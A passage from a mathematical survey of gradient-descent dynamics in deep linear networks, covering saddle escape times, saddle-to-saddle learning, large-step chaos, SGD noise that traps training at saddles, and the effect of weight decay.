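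$$\frac{\rho_0^{-(L-2)}-r^{-(L-2)}}{(L-2)\,s^*},$$

and for two layers at least $\log(r/\rho_0)/\sigma_1$. With $\sigma_1=1$, growing from size 0.1 to size 1 takes at least 2.3 units of time at depth 2, 15.6 at depth 3 and about 3,700 at depth 5. This extends the solid slow region of the scalar chain to matrices of any width, since no choice of direction avoids the wait.

The escape time depends on $\alpha$ through a scaling rule. On $P$, the trajectory from $\alpha\theta_0$ is the trajectory from $\theta_0$ scaled by $\alpha$ and slowed by a factor of $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$. Jacot and colleagues obtain an escape time of order $\log(1/\alpha)$ for two layers and $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ for deeper networks. Making all initial weights ten times smaller adds about $2.3/\sigma_1$ to the escape time at depth 2, but multiplies it by 10 at depth 3 and by 1,000 at depth 5. In deep networks, most of this time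 passes while the weights are still close to their initial size. Along a fixed escape direction, the time left after the weights have doubled is half of the total at depth 3 and an eighth at depth 5.

Greater depth also separates the modes more sharply. Suppose all layers start out diagonal, with every diagonal entry equal to $\alpha = 0.01$, and the target has strengths 2 and 1. When the entries for mode 1 approach 1, those for mode 2 have reached 0.1 at depth 2, but only 0.02 at depth 3 and 0.013 at depth 5. By then, the entries for mode 2 have grown by a power of $1/\alpha$ with two layers, but only by a constant factor, however small $\alpha$ is, with three or more.

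### The first escape

Jacot and colleagues prove that the full loss behaves like $P$ during the first escape. They assume that $\sigma_1$ is larger than all other strengths, draw $\theta_0$ from a Gaussian distribution and start gradient flow at $\alpha\theta_0$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the trajectory, shifted in time by an amount that grows without bound, converges to the path of a network with one hidden unit per layer, embedded in the wide network by a rotation of each hidden layer. This path leads from the origin to a saddle whose product has rank one and contains only the strongest mode. The limit is the same for all starting points, apart from the rotations.

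The proof first considers gradient flow on the polynomial $P$. For almost every $\theta_0$, if this flow does not end at a saddle of $P$, its direction converges to a fastest escape direction. For small $\alpha$, the flow on the full loss stays close enough to the flow on $P$ to enter a cone around the fastest directions, and it cannot leave the cone until it reaches a fixed distance from the origin. It therefore leaves the origin at almost the top speed. The proof then establishes a one-to-one correspondence between the fast escape paths of $P$ and those of the full loss. The correspondence applies to paths with speed above $\frac{L-1}{L+1}s^*$ for $L\ge3$ and above $\frac13s^*$ for two layers. The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives a similar correspondence between a flow and its linearisation, but it doesn't preserve speeds, and there is no useful linearisation at a saddle with a zero Hessian.

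The theorem requires that the flow on $P$ starting from $\theta_0$ does not converge to a saddle of $P$. Jacot and colleagues show that almost every start satisfies this condition for two and three layers. They were unable to prove this for four or more layers, so they assume the condition there. At least half of all Gaussian starts satisfy it, because $P$ is zero at each of its critical points and the flow never raises $P$, so a start with $P(\theta_0)<0$ cannot converge to a critical point. Flipping the sign of one layer flips the sign of $P$, so half of Gaussian starts have $P(\theta_0)<0$. The theorem therefore holds with probability one up to depth 3 and with probability at least one half at greater depths. They conjecture that the probability is one at every depth.

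The argument that gave the exact basin also proves the conjecture for chains of scalar weights. Jacot and colleagues also argue that balanced weights always satisfy the assumption. This claim fails in a chain, where training goes straight to the origin if the weights have equal magnitudes and a negative product.

If $P(\theta_0)<0$ and $\alpha$ is small enough, the loss starts below $\tfrac12\|\Sigma\|_F^2$, its value at every saddle where the network has learned nothing. The loss never rises during training, so the run cannot end at any of them. At every depth, these saddles therefore trap at most about half of the starts in a small ball around the origin. But the theorem describes the limit as $\alpha$ shrinks for a fixed $\theta_0$, so it does not rule out that a later saddle traps some starts at a given $\alpha$.

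### Initial variance and network width

In practice the initial variance depends on the width. Jacot and colleagues consider networks with hidden layers of equal width $w$ and independent Gaussian weights of variance $w^{-\gamma}$, and calculate how far a random start lies from the nearest global minimum and from the nearest saddle. The table gives these distances up to constant factors as $w$ grows.

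| Exponent $\gamma$ | Distance to nearest minimum | Distance to nearest saddle |
|---|---|---|
| from $1-1/L$ to 1 | $w^{-(1-\gamma)(L-1)/2}$, shrinks | $w^{(1-\gamma)/2}$, grows |
| 1 | constant | constant |
| above 1 | constant | $w^{-(\gamma-1)/2}$, shrinks |

In the first row, the product of the first $L-1$ layers has large singular values, so a tiny change to the last layer is enough to fit the target. The weights stay near their initial values, and the loss falls exponentially without plateaus. In the last row, every starting point is close to a saddle, because setting only the first and last layers to zero gives a saddle. These two layers contain about $(d_x+d_y)w$ weights, and their squared norm is about $(d_x+d_y)w^{1-\gamma}$.

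A start near the origin is often closer to another saddle. In a wide network, the $(L-2)w^2$ weights in the middle layers hold most of the squared norm. With four layers, width 100, ten inputs and outputs and $\gamma=2$, a typical start is 1.5 from the origin but at most about 0.45 from a saddle that has the same random middle layers and zeros in the first and last layers.

Such a saddle is strict, but its downward curvature weakens with width. For three layers, the steepest downward curvature is about $2\sigma_1w^{-(\gamma-1)/2}$, so at $\gamma=2$ a network of width 10,000 has a tenth of the curvature of one of width 100. For two layers, the curvature stays at $\sigma_1$, and the time to escape grows only like $\log w$. This is consistent with the earlier finding that width shrinks the slow region of a two-layer network, because that finding was for a starting ball of fixed size, while here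 the initialization variance falls as the width grows.

Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000 on a $5\times5$ target with strengths 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, using ten random seeds for each. With $\gamma<1$, the plateaus disappeared as the width grew. With $\gamma=1$ they remained, and were about as long at width 100 as at width 1,000. With $\gamma>1$ they grew longer with width. In a second experiment, the networks had to complete a $30\times30$ matrix of rank one from a fifth of its entries. With $\gamma<1$ the learned matrix had almost full rank, and its error on the missing entries was no lower than if every entry had been predicted as zero. With $\gamma>1$, the small initial weights that delay training also led to a low-rank solution, and the error approached zero.

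### From saddle to saddle

After the first escape, the network is near a saddle with one learned mode. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that, as $\alpha$ goes to zero, the network continues through a sequence of saddles of increasing rank and behaves between them like a network of width one, then two, then three. They call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A four-layer network of width 100, trained to complete a $10\times10$ matrix of rank three, showed three plateaus, which matches the conjecture.

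In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) describe this process as an algorithm called Greedy Low-Rank Learning. They study a two-layer network whose second layer is the transpose of its first, so that the product is $W=UU^\top$, and a convex loss $\tfrac12f(W)$. The algorithm starts with a single column in $U$ and trains until the gradient vanishes. If $-\nabla f(W)$ then has a positive eigenvalue, the algorithm adds a tiny column to $U$ along the top eigenvector and trains again. Otherwise it stops.

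Near the origin $dU/dt\approx-\nabla f(0)\,U$, which is a continuous version of power iteration, the standard method for finding a top eigenvector by repeated multiplication. Li and colleagues use this to prove that gradient flow follows the first phase of the algorithm as the initial scale goes to zero, provided the top eigenvalue is unique. For later phases, the theorem also requires the trajectory to arrive at the saddle with some component along the next top eigenvector. In experiments on $20\times20$ matrices of rank three with 30% of the entries observed, gradient descent stayed closer to the algorithm's path when the initial scale was smaller. They also used the first phase to refute a conjecture that small starts find the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). In their $4\times4$ counterexample, gradient flow converges to a rank-one solution with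 nuclear norm 20,002, although another solution has nuclear norm 400.

When the network sees the whole target, the sequence is explicit. From $U=\sqrt\alpha\,I$, mode $i$ jumps from almost zero to its full strength at about

$$t_i=\frac{1}{2\sigma_i}\log\frac1\alpha .$$

For modes of strength 3 and 1 and $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the jumps come at times 1.5 and 4.6. Because the weaker mode grows throughout the first wait, the waits do not multiply from one saddle to the next as they do in the construction of Du and colleagues. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives the full sequence of waits and jumps for two-layer networks from a closed-form solution. Training stays near each strict saddle for a time of order $\log(1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the initial scale, and then moves on in a time of order one.

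The conjecture remains unproved for deeper networks, and Jacot and colleagues identify two obstacles. First, a trajectory might reach the second saddle along an exceptional direction that has no component along the escape direction. Small random perturbations, as in the perturbed descent of Jin and colleagues, would remove this obstacle. Second, the rank-one saddle has both curved and flat directions. This mixture also keeps the blow-up method from settling such saddles, because no single homogeneous polynomial describes the escape. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

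Li and colleagues have a partial result for depth three or more. If every layer starts as the same small multiple of the identity, early training follows a deep version of their algorithm, and the initial scale need not be as small as with two layers. The example with strengths 2 and 1 shows why, because at depth 3 the second mode stays far behind the first.

### Networks with activation functions

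A smooth activation function $\phi$ with $\phi(0)=0$ and slope $\phi'(0)>0$ is almost linear for small inputs. Near the origin, a nonlinear network therefore computes approximately $\phi'(0)^{L-1}W_L\cdots W_1x$, and its loss has the same leading polynomial as that of a linear network, up to a constant factor. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, turn this into a law for the escape time. They consider gradient flow on the squared loss for networks with one output. The first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at a scale of order one. With inputs $x$, targets $y$ and $\Gamma=\|\mathbb E[yx]\|$, the strength of the linear correlation between them, the escape time is of order

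$$\frac1\Gamma\ \ (r=1),\qquad \frac1\Gamma\log\frac1\varepsilon\ \ (r=2),\qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{\,r-2}}\ \ (r\ge3).$$

The exponent depends only on the number of layers that start small, while the total depth changes the constant in front. In a chain of ten linear weights, the delay is millions of units of time if all ten start at 0.1, but a few units if only two start at 0.1 and the rest start at 1.

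The proof reduces the weights to one growing channel. When the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, let $Y$ be the squared factor by which the first layer stretches the direction $\mathbb E[yx]$, and let $\lambda$ be the overlap of the linearised network with the linear part of the target. Near the origin they drive each other:

$$\frac{dY}{dt}\approx2\Gamma\lambda,\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}\ge c\,\Gamma\,Y^{r-1}$$

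for a constant $c>0$. Dividing the second relation by the first shows that $\lambda^2$ grows at least in proportion to $Y^r$. So $Y$ grows at a speed of at least order $\Gamma Y^{r/2}$, and integrating from $Y\approx\varepsilon^2$ gives the upper bound on the escape time in all three cases. A limit on how fast the weights can grow gives the matching lower bound.

This argument holds only if the small layers grow together, which the conservation law guarantees in a linear network. With an activation function $\phi$, the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers changes at a rate that depends on $z\phi'(z)-\phi(z)$, where $z$ is the input to a hidden unit. For tanh, this expression is about $-\tfrac23z^3$, which is negligible while the weights are small.

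Rawal and DeWeese tested the law with $r$ from 1 to 6. For each $r$ they fitted one constant at the smallest initial scale, and the escape times they then predicted at the other scales closely matched the observed ones. The predictions also held for inputs from MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For targets built from several nonlinear features, $\Gamma$ predicted the escape time with an average error below 1%. Adding up the features' strengths while ignoring how their directions cancel gave an error of 49%.

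The linear analysis carries over to nonlinear networks only through the first escape. With one output, the correlation $\mathbb E[yx]$ is a single vector, so all the features start to grow along the same direction. The theory does not describe how the network then learns the nonlinear part of the target. If the inputs and targets have no linear correlation, $\Gamma$ is zero and the law does not apply. The law also requires the initial overlap $\lambda$ to be positive, which excludes half of the draws when the random weights are symmetric. The excluded draws are the starts with $P>0$, the same half that the assumption of Jacot and colleagues has to cover in linear networks of four or more layers. The 2026 law therefore gives the escape delay only for starts that are already moving away from the origin, and it leaves open what share of the others a nonlinear network might trap.

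ReLU networks match linear ones less closely, even during the first escape, because ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, has a kink at the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that the fastest escape direction has approximately rank one only in the deeper layers. In layer $\ell$, the share of the sum of squared singular values that comes from all but the largest falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt\ell$. They also construct a small dataset for which the fastest direction has rank two in the first weight matrix and rank one in all later ones. In a linear network with a unique strongest mode, the fastest direction has rank one in every layer.

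## Finite step sizes and noisy gradients

Gradient flow idealises real training, which takes finite steps and usually estimates each gradient from a small random sample of the data. Finite steps split the basin of a strict saddle into many pieces, but the basin still has zero volume for almost every step size. Noise can have a larger effect because it can turn a strict saddle into an attractor.

### What a finite step changes

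In the two-weight network with target 1, let $e=1-w_1w_2$ be the error again, and let $a$ and $b$ be the coordinates along and across the line $w_1=w_2$. One step of gradient descent gives

$$a_{\text{new}}=(1+\eta e)\,a,\qquad b_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta e)\,b .$$

Gradient flow keeps the product $ab$ constant, but each of these steps multiplies it by $1-\eta^2e^2$. On the plateau, where $e\approx1$, a step size of $\eta=0.01$ shrinks the product by about one part in 10,000 per step, or about 5% over 500 steps.

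A finite step can also send different points to the same place. The factor $1+\eta e$ is zero wherever $w_1w_2=1+1/\eta$, so one step moves every point of that hyperbola onto the line $w_1=-w_2$, which leads to the saddle. At $\eta=0.5$, one step moves $(\sqrt3,\sqrt3)$ to the origin. It moves the nearby start $(1.73,\,1.73)$ to $(0.006,\,0.006)$, and training then needs about a dozen steps to leave a plateau that gradient flow from the same start would never reach.

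Finally, gradient descent can diverge if the step size is too large. Starting from $(3,3)$, it converges to the minimum $(1,1)$ at $\eta=0.24$, but the weights grow without limit at $\eta=0.26$. At $\eta=0.25$, the weights alternate between $(3,3)$ and $(-3,-3)$ indefinitely.

### Step sizes that guarantee convergence

For matrices, one step changes the conserved matrix $C_j$ of layers $j$ and $j+1$ by

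$$\eta^2\big(G_{j+1}^\top G_{j+1}-G_jG_j^\top\big),$$

where $G_j$ is the gradient with respect to $W_j$. The proof that gradient flow converges needs $C_j$ to keep the weights bounded, so a proof for gradient descent has to control this drift.

Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, do so by induction over the steps. As long as the weights are bounded, so is the Hessian, and a small enough step lowers the loss by at least a fixed fraction $s$ of $\eta\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$. The loss can only fall by its initial value $\mathcal L(0)$ in total. The sum of $\eta\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$ over all steps is therefore at most $\mathcal L(0)/s$, and the total drift of $C_j$ is at most of order $\eta\,\mathcal L(0)/s$. If the step size keeps every $C_j$ below a chosen $\delta$ in spectral norm (the largest singular value),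 then

$$\|W_j\|^2\le\|W_L\cdots W_1\|^{2/L}+(L+1)^2\delta ,$$

so the weights stay bounded at the next step as well. Łojasiewicz's theorem then gives convergence to a critical point, provided that the step sizes add up to infinity. Otherwise, training could come to a halt on a slope.

A single upper bound on the step size works for every starting point in a fixed bounded set. Under this bound, with steps that are constant or shrink to zero no faster than $1/t$ in the step number $t$, Nguegnang and colleagues extend the global-minimum result for two layers and the rank-$k$ theorem for deeper networks to gradient descent. Both results hold for almost every starting point in the set. The overfitting conjecture remains open for gradient descent too.

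For a given initial loss and given data, the limit falls roughly like $1/L^3$ with depth, rather than exponentially. It is still conservative. For the two-weight network started at $(0.1,\,0.1)$ with target 1, the best choice of $\delta$ allows step sizes up to 0.038, while gradient descent from almost every point near this start converges at any step size below 1.

### Avoiding strict saddles without a bound on the gradient

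Musat and Boumal show that gradient descent avoids strict saddles when the derivative of its update is invertible at almost every point, and that this condition holds for any twice-differentiable loss at almost every step size. The derivative at a point $x$ is $I-\eta\nabla^2f(x)$. Its determinant is a polynomial in $\eta$ that equals 1 at $\eta=0$, so it is zero for only finitely many step sizes. By Fubini's theorem, for almost every step size the determinant is then zero only on a set of points with zero volume.

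At some step sizes, gradient descent converges to a strict saddle from a set of starting points with positive measure. Their counterexample is a smooth function of two variables that equals $\tfrac12(x_1^2-x_2^2)$ within distance 1 of the origin and $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ beyond distance 2. With $\eta=1$, one step takes every point in the outer region to the strict saddle at the origin. With $\eta=0.99$, one step takes these points to a hundredth of their original distance from the origin, and almost all of them escape. No step size has this problem in a linear network with three or more layers. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so the Jacobian of the gradient descent step has determinant 1 there, and the polynomial argument from the two-weight network applies at every step size.

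Many programs choose the step size by a backtracking line search, which starts with a large step $\bar\eta$ and repeatedly multiplies it by a factor $\tau<1$ until the loss falls by at least a set fraction of $\eta\|\nabla f\|^2$. The accepted step can jump when the weights change slightly, so the update is not a smooth map and the usual theorem does not apply. Musat and Boumal modify the search so that, once the gradient is small, it starts from the last accepted step instead of returning to $\bar\eta$. If a run converges, its step size must then eventually stop changing, and after that the method is ordinary gradient descent. Before then, it applies one of countably many sequences of smooth maps, so the earlier countability argument still works. For almost every $\bar\eta$, the modified search therefore avoids strict saddles, but it can still converge to non-strict ones, such as the saddle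 of $x^3$ at 0.

### The exact critical step for a product of two vectors

How large may the step size be before training fails? Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, answer this exactly for the loss $\tfrac12(u^\top v-y)^2$ with two vectors $u$ and $v$. This is a linear network with one input, one output and any number of hidden units. Write $S=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$ for the squared size of the starting weights. For almost every start, gradient descent converges to a global minimum if $\eta$ is below

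$$\eta^*=\min\left\{\frac1{|y|},\ \frac{8}{S+\sqrt{S^2-16\,y\,(u^\top v-y)}}\right\}$$

and fails to reach any minimum if $\eta$ is above it. For $u=v=3$ and $y=1$, we have $S=18$, the square root is $\sqrt{324-128}=14$, and $\eta^*=8/32=0.25$, which is the step at which the run above bounced between $(3,3)$ and $(-3,-3)$.

The limit $1/|y|$ comes from the sharpness of the minima, meaning the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at each one. The sharpness of a minimum equals $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$, which is at least $2|y|$. Gradient descent is unstable at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, so it is unstable at every minimum when $\eta>1/|y|$.

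For a fixed $\eta$, solving the condition $\eta<\eta^*$ for the weights gives an ellipsoid. In the two-weight network with target 1 it is the ellipse

$$\frac{\eta\,a^2}{4+2\eta}+\frac{\eta\,b^2}{4-2\eta}<1 .$$

At $\eta=0.25$, the ellipse has half-axes of 4.24 along the line $w_1=w_2$ and 3.74 perpendicular to it. At $\eta=0.01$, both are about 20. The true convergence region differs from the ellipse only by a set of zero area. Some starting points inside the ellipse lead to the saddle, and some outside it jump exactly onto a minimum.

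### The basin of the saddle near the edge

The proof reduces the weights to two numbers, $z=\eta(u^\top v-y)$ and $\eta S$, whose next values depend only on their current ones. The quantity under the 8 in the formula, multiplied by $\eta$, never increases while it is below 8 and never decreases while it is above 8. Starts on the boundary of the ellipsoid have exactly the value 8 and stay on the boundary. There $z$ lies between $-2$ and 2 and follows the rule

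$$z_{\text{new}}=z^3-3z .$$

Substituting $z=2\cos\theta$ turns this into $\theta_{\text{new}}=3\theta$. Each step triples any error in the angle, so an error of one in a million grows to the size of the whole interval in about 13 steps.

Topological entropy measures how fast the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with their length. Here that number triples with every step, so the entropy on the boundary is $\log 3$. The entropy of gradient descent on the whole weight space is at least as large, and positive entropy is a standard sign of chaos.

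The same rule gives the points where the saddle's basin meets the boundary. In the two-weight network, the line $w_1=-w_2$ meets the boundary at $z=-2$. A boundary point is at $z=-2$ after $n$ steps if $3^n\theta$ is an odd multiple of $\pi$. This holds for $(3^n+1)/2$ values of $z$, which is 2 values for one step, 122 for five and 29,525 for ten. For $n=1$ the new value is $z=1$, the hyperbola $w_1w_2=1+1/\eta$ from before. As $n$ grows, these values fill the interval more densely, and a curve of starting points that lead to the saddle passes through each of them.

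Liang and Montúfar prove that every ball around every boundary point, however small, contains starts that converge to the saddle and starts that converge to minima of any attainable size. The basins of the saddle and of the minima too sharp to be stable still have measure zero. But if the start is drawn at random from such a ball, the final sharpness can land anywhere between $2|y|$ and $2/\eta$ with positive probability. For $\eta=0.25$ and target $y=1$, this range is 2 to 8.

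These results carry over to two-layer matrix networks whose modes are initially uncoupled, as when the weights are initialized to multiples of the identity, because each mode then evolves as a separate two-vector problem. Such initializations have zero volume in parameter space. For general initializations and deeper matrix products, Liang and Montúfar report experiments but prove no theorem. The final sharpness also became unpredictable at large step sizes in a three-layer ReLU network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10.

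### A fractal boundary

Without a penalty, the boundary of the convergence region is smooth, and only the point a run converges to is hard to predict. Adding an L2 penalty $\tfrac\lambda2(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)$ to the loss also makes it hard to predict whether a run converges. Liang and Montúfar prove that the boundary is then self-similar, consisting of three distorted copies of itself in the plane of $u^\top v$ and $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$.

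The case $y=0$ suggests why. Gradient descent converges from very large initial weights as long as $u^\top v$ is small enough, because the penalty shrinks the weights before the error can blow up. The region of convergence therefore has a spike that extends to infinity. Each step of gradient descent folds the plane over itself three times near the boundary, which reproduces the spike at ever smaller scales.

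For $y=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.2$ they estimate numerically that the boundary has a box-counting dimension of 1.249, so covering it takes about $\varepsilon^{-1.249}$ boxes of side $\varepsilon$, whereas a smooth curve needs about $\varepsilon^{-1}$. If the start is known only to within $\varepsilon$, the share of starts with an uncertain outcome shrinks like $\varepsilon^{0.751}$. Knowing the start ten times more precisely therefore reduces that share by a factor of 5.6, rather than by 10 as it would for a smooth boundary.

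Small step sizes are well outside the chaotic zone. With $y=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, gradient descent from almost every starting point near $u=v=3$ converges if $\eta$ is below 0.244, and it converges to the nearest minimum if $\eta$ is below 0.122. The saddle's basin still has zero volume with the penalty.

### Noise that vanishes at the saddle

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the gradient with an average over a minibatch of a few randomly chosen training examples. The resulting noise is often thought to push training off saddles, as the random displacements in perturbed gradient descent do. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that this works only if the noise persists at the saddle. The noise vanishes at the origin of a linear network, because each example's gradient contains a product of other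 weights and is zero there. Likewise, if all weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, no minibatch can change them.

Near such a saddle the noise multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.9 or by 0.3 with equal chance. The average factor is 1.1, so after 100 steps the expected weight is almost 14,000 times its initial value. But the logarithm changes on average by

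$$\tfrac12(\log1.9+\log0.3)=-0.28 ,$$

so the typical weight after 100 steps is smaller than at the start by a factor of more than $10^{12}$. Only about one run in a thousand ends above its starting value, and those few runs carry the whole average.

The two-weight network behaves this way on a dataset of two examples, both with input 1, whose targets are 0.9 and −0.7. The best product of the weights is the mean target, 0.1. Full-batch gradient descent with $\eta=1$ leaves the origin because $a$ grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. SGD with one example at a time multiplies $a$ by 1.9 or 0.3 and $b$ by 0.1 or 1.7, depending on the example. Both shrink overall, so training ends at the saddle.

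| Step size | Coordinate $a$ | Coordinate $b$ | Outcome near the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.32 | grows | shrinks | escapes towards the correct sign |
| 0.32 to 1.63 | shrinks | shrinks | converges to the saddle |
| 1.63 to 1.95 | shrinks | grows | escapes towards the wrong sign |
| above 1.95 | grows | grows | unstable |

Ziyin and colleagues find the same four phases in a family of such problems. Their criterion for one direction is exact. If the curvature $h$ varies from one minibatch to the next, the distance to the saddle tends to zero in probability if and only if the mean of $\log|1-\eta h|$ is negative. For moderate steps, this is approximately

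$$\eta>\frac{-2\,\mathbb E[h]}{\mathbb E[h^2]} ,$$

which compares the average downward curvature with the size of its fluctuations. In the example, the approximate threshold is 0.31 and the exact one 0.317. Larger minibatches fluctuate less. At $\eta=1$, SGD on the two examples still collapses with batches of three, drawn with replacement, but escapes with batches of four.

In several dimensions, the mean logarithm becomes the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which the logarithm of the distance to the saddle changes. The saddle is attracting when this exponent is negative. This does not contradict the theorems that strict saddles have basins of measure zero, because those theorems apply to one fixed map, or a list of maps chosen in advance, whose expanding directions do not change. Here, the direction that expands on one minibatch contracts on another.

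Definitions of stability based on averages do not capture the convergence of individual runs to a saddle. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the average distance to a saddle tends to zero only from a measure-zero set of starting points, even when almost every individual run converges to the saddle.

Their theory covers the linearised dynamics around a saddle. To test it, they trained a two-layer linear network with 200 inputs, hidden units and outputs on noisy targets. The region of step sizes and noise levels in which the learned matrix lost rank agreed well with the prediction. A tanh network behaved similarly. To make the prediction, they treated the curvature matrices as diagonal, because Lyapunov exponents are hard to calculate in general.

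### Weak modes that never grow

For two-layer linear networks, the same mechanism determines which modes SGD can learn. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, approximate SGD by a stochastic differential equation, which is gradient flow with random noise. They assume inputs with uncorrelated components of unit variance, balanced layers already aligned with the modes, and noise of a matching form with amplitude $\zeta$. The learned strength $s_i$ of each mode then evolves independently:

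$$ds_i=2s_i\big(\sigma_i+\tfrac12\eta\zeta^2-s_i\big)\,dt+2\sqrt{\eta\zeta^2}\;s_i\,dB_t ,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion. By the rules of stochastic calculus, the logarithm of a small $s_i$ drifts at the rate $2\sigma_i-\eta\zeta^2$. A mode with $\sigma_i<\eta\zeta^2/2$ therefore dies out, and the network never learns it.

With modes of strength 3 and 1 and $\eta\zeta^2=4$, the threshold is 2. The network still learns the stronger mode, but noise lowers its average learned strength to 1. The weaker mode shrinks towards zero, and the network stays at the strict saddle where only the stronger mode is learned.

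Lowering the step size lets the mode grow, but the wait is longer if the run has spent more time at the large step size. If $\eta$ drops by a factor of ten, the weak mode goes from shrinking at the rate 2 to growing at the rate $2-0.4=1.6$, so each unit of time at the large step size adds about 1.25 units to the wait. Chen, Kunin and colleagues see an advantage in this, because weak modes often consist of noise in the data, and a network that never learns them generalises better. In image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a longer first phase at a high learning rate left fewer independent hidden units and gave higher test accuracy after the learning rate dropped, even though training loss had already levelled off.

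The extension from the differential equation to discrete steps is left open. On the two-example dataset, the differential equation predicts that collapse begins at $\eta=0.3125$, close to the exact value of 0.317. But it also predicts that the saddle stays attractive at every larger step size, whereas discrete SGD leaves the saddle again when the step size exceeds 1.63.

Later theory has applied Lyapunov exponents to minima rather than saddles. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a theorem that, at generic global minima of networks that fit their data exactly, SGD is locally stable if the exponent is negative and not locally stable if it is positive. Extending this result beyond the neighbourhood of a minimum remains difficult.

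### Stochastic descent on networks of any depth

The general convergence theorem for SGD on deep linear networks is recent. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, add to the squared loss the penalty

$$\lambda\big(\tfrac12\|W_1\|_F^2+\dots+\tfrac12\|W_L\|_F^2\big)^{\beta}\qquad\text{with }\beta\ge L .$$

When $\beta=L$, $\lambda$ must also exceed a threshold that depends on the data. The step sizes must not be too large, and their sum must be infinite while the sum of their squares is finite, as for steps proportional to $1/k$. Under these conditions, with probability one, the loss converges, and both the gradient and the distance from the weights to the set of critical points tend to zero.

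The main difficulty is keeping the weights bounded, since a minibatch gradient can grow like the weights to the power $2L-1$ and SGD has no conservation law to limit their growth. The penalty's gradient grows like the power $2\beta-1$, so beyond some radius it exceeds the loss gradient in size on every minibatch. Once the weights are bounded, the shrinking steps average out the noise. SGD then follows gradient flow more and more closely over any fixed time interval, and its limit points are critical points.

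The penalty is there to make the proof work, and whether SGD converges on the plain squared loss is still an open question. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to $\beta=1$, which the theorem does not cover for networks with more than one layer. In experiments with three and four layers, the weights stayed bounded even when the exponent and the step sizes violated the theorem's conditions.

The theorem also doesn't determine which critical point the weights approach, or whether they settle at a single one. The two-example dataset suggests that shrinking steps help SGD escape strict saddles. Near the origin, the logarithm of $a$ changes by about $0.1\eta_k-0.33\eta_k^2$ per step on average, and the penalty has no effect at this order because $\beta\ge2$. The step sizes have an infinite sum, while the sum of their squares is finite, so the first term, which pushes the weights outward, eventually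 dominates even if large early steps kept the weights near the saddle for a long time. At a non-strict saddle there is no such push at first order in the weights, and nobody has shown that SGD avoids these points in deep matrix networks.

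## Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step, usually to discourage solutions with large weights. Under gradient flow it amounts to adding a penalty to the loss. For the chain of $L$ weights with target 1, the penalised loss is

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12(w_1\cdots w_L-1)^2+\tfrac c2\,(w_1^2+\dots+w_L^2),$$

where $c$ is small and positive. With $p$ for the product and $e=1-p$ for the error, each weight now moves at the speed

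$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=e\prod_{i\ne j}w_i-c\,w_j .$$

The penalty breaks the conservation law, so the difference between two squared weights decays like $e^{-2ct}$ instead of staying constant. A critical point must therefore have weights of equal magnitude. For three weights, the coordinate axes consist of saddles when there is no penalty, but with the penalty the origin is the only point on them that is still critical.

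With two weights, the flow is $da/dt=(e-c)\,a$ and $db/dt=-(e+c)\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the coordinates along and across the line $w_1=w_2$. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues $c-1$ and $c+1$. As long as $c$ is below 1, the origin is still a strict saddle and its basin is still the line $w_1=-w_2$, but escape takes $1/(1-c)$ times as long as without weight decay.

With three or more weights, the fit term varies only at order $L$ near the origin, so the Hessian there is $c$ times the identity. The origin is therefore a local minimum for any $c > 0$, and its basin has positive volume. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, prove this for networks of any width with one output, including networks with dropout (random noise in the hidden units). In their setting, the origin is either a saddle or the global minimum when the network has one hidden layer.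 With two or more hidden layers, it is always a local minimum, but often not a global one.

The difference comes from how the penalty grows with the product $\rho$ of the weights. For a given $\rho$, the penalty is smallest when all the weights have magnitude $|\rho|^{1/L}$, and it then equals $\tfrac{cL}2|\rho|^{2/L}$. Near $\rho=0$, increasing $\rho$ reduces the data loss with slope 1. With two weights, the smallest penalty is $c|\rho|$, which grows with slope $c$, so increasing $\rho$ from zero lowers the total loss if $c<1$. With three or more, $|\rho|^{2/L}$ is infinitely steep at zero, so the penalty grows faster than the data loss falls near zero, however small $c>0$ is.

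Kamber and Parhi (2026) use this reformulation in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* to find when zero is also the best product overall. For three weights and target 1, this happens when $c$ exceeds 0.397. At that value the best product jumps from 0.5 to 0, whereas with two weights it falls continuously as $1-c$. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the same contrast as a first-order phase transition for two or more hidden layers and a second-order one for a single hidden layer.

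### The radius of the trap

If all weights equal $w>0$, they stay equal, and

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w\,\big[w^{L-2}(1-w^L)-c\big].$$

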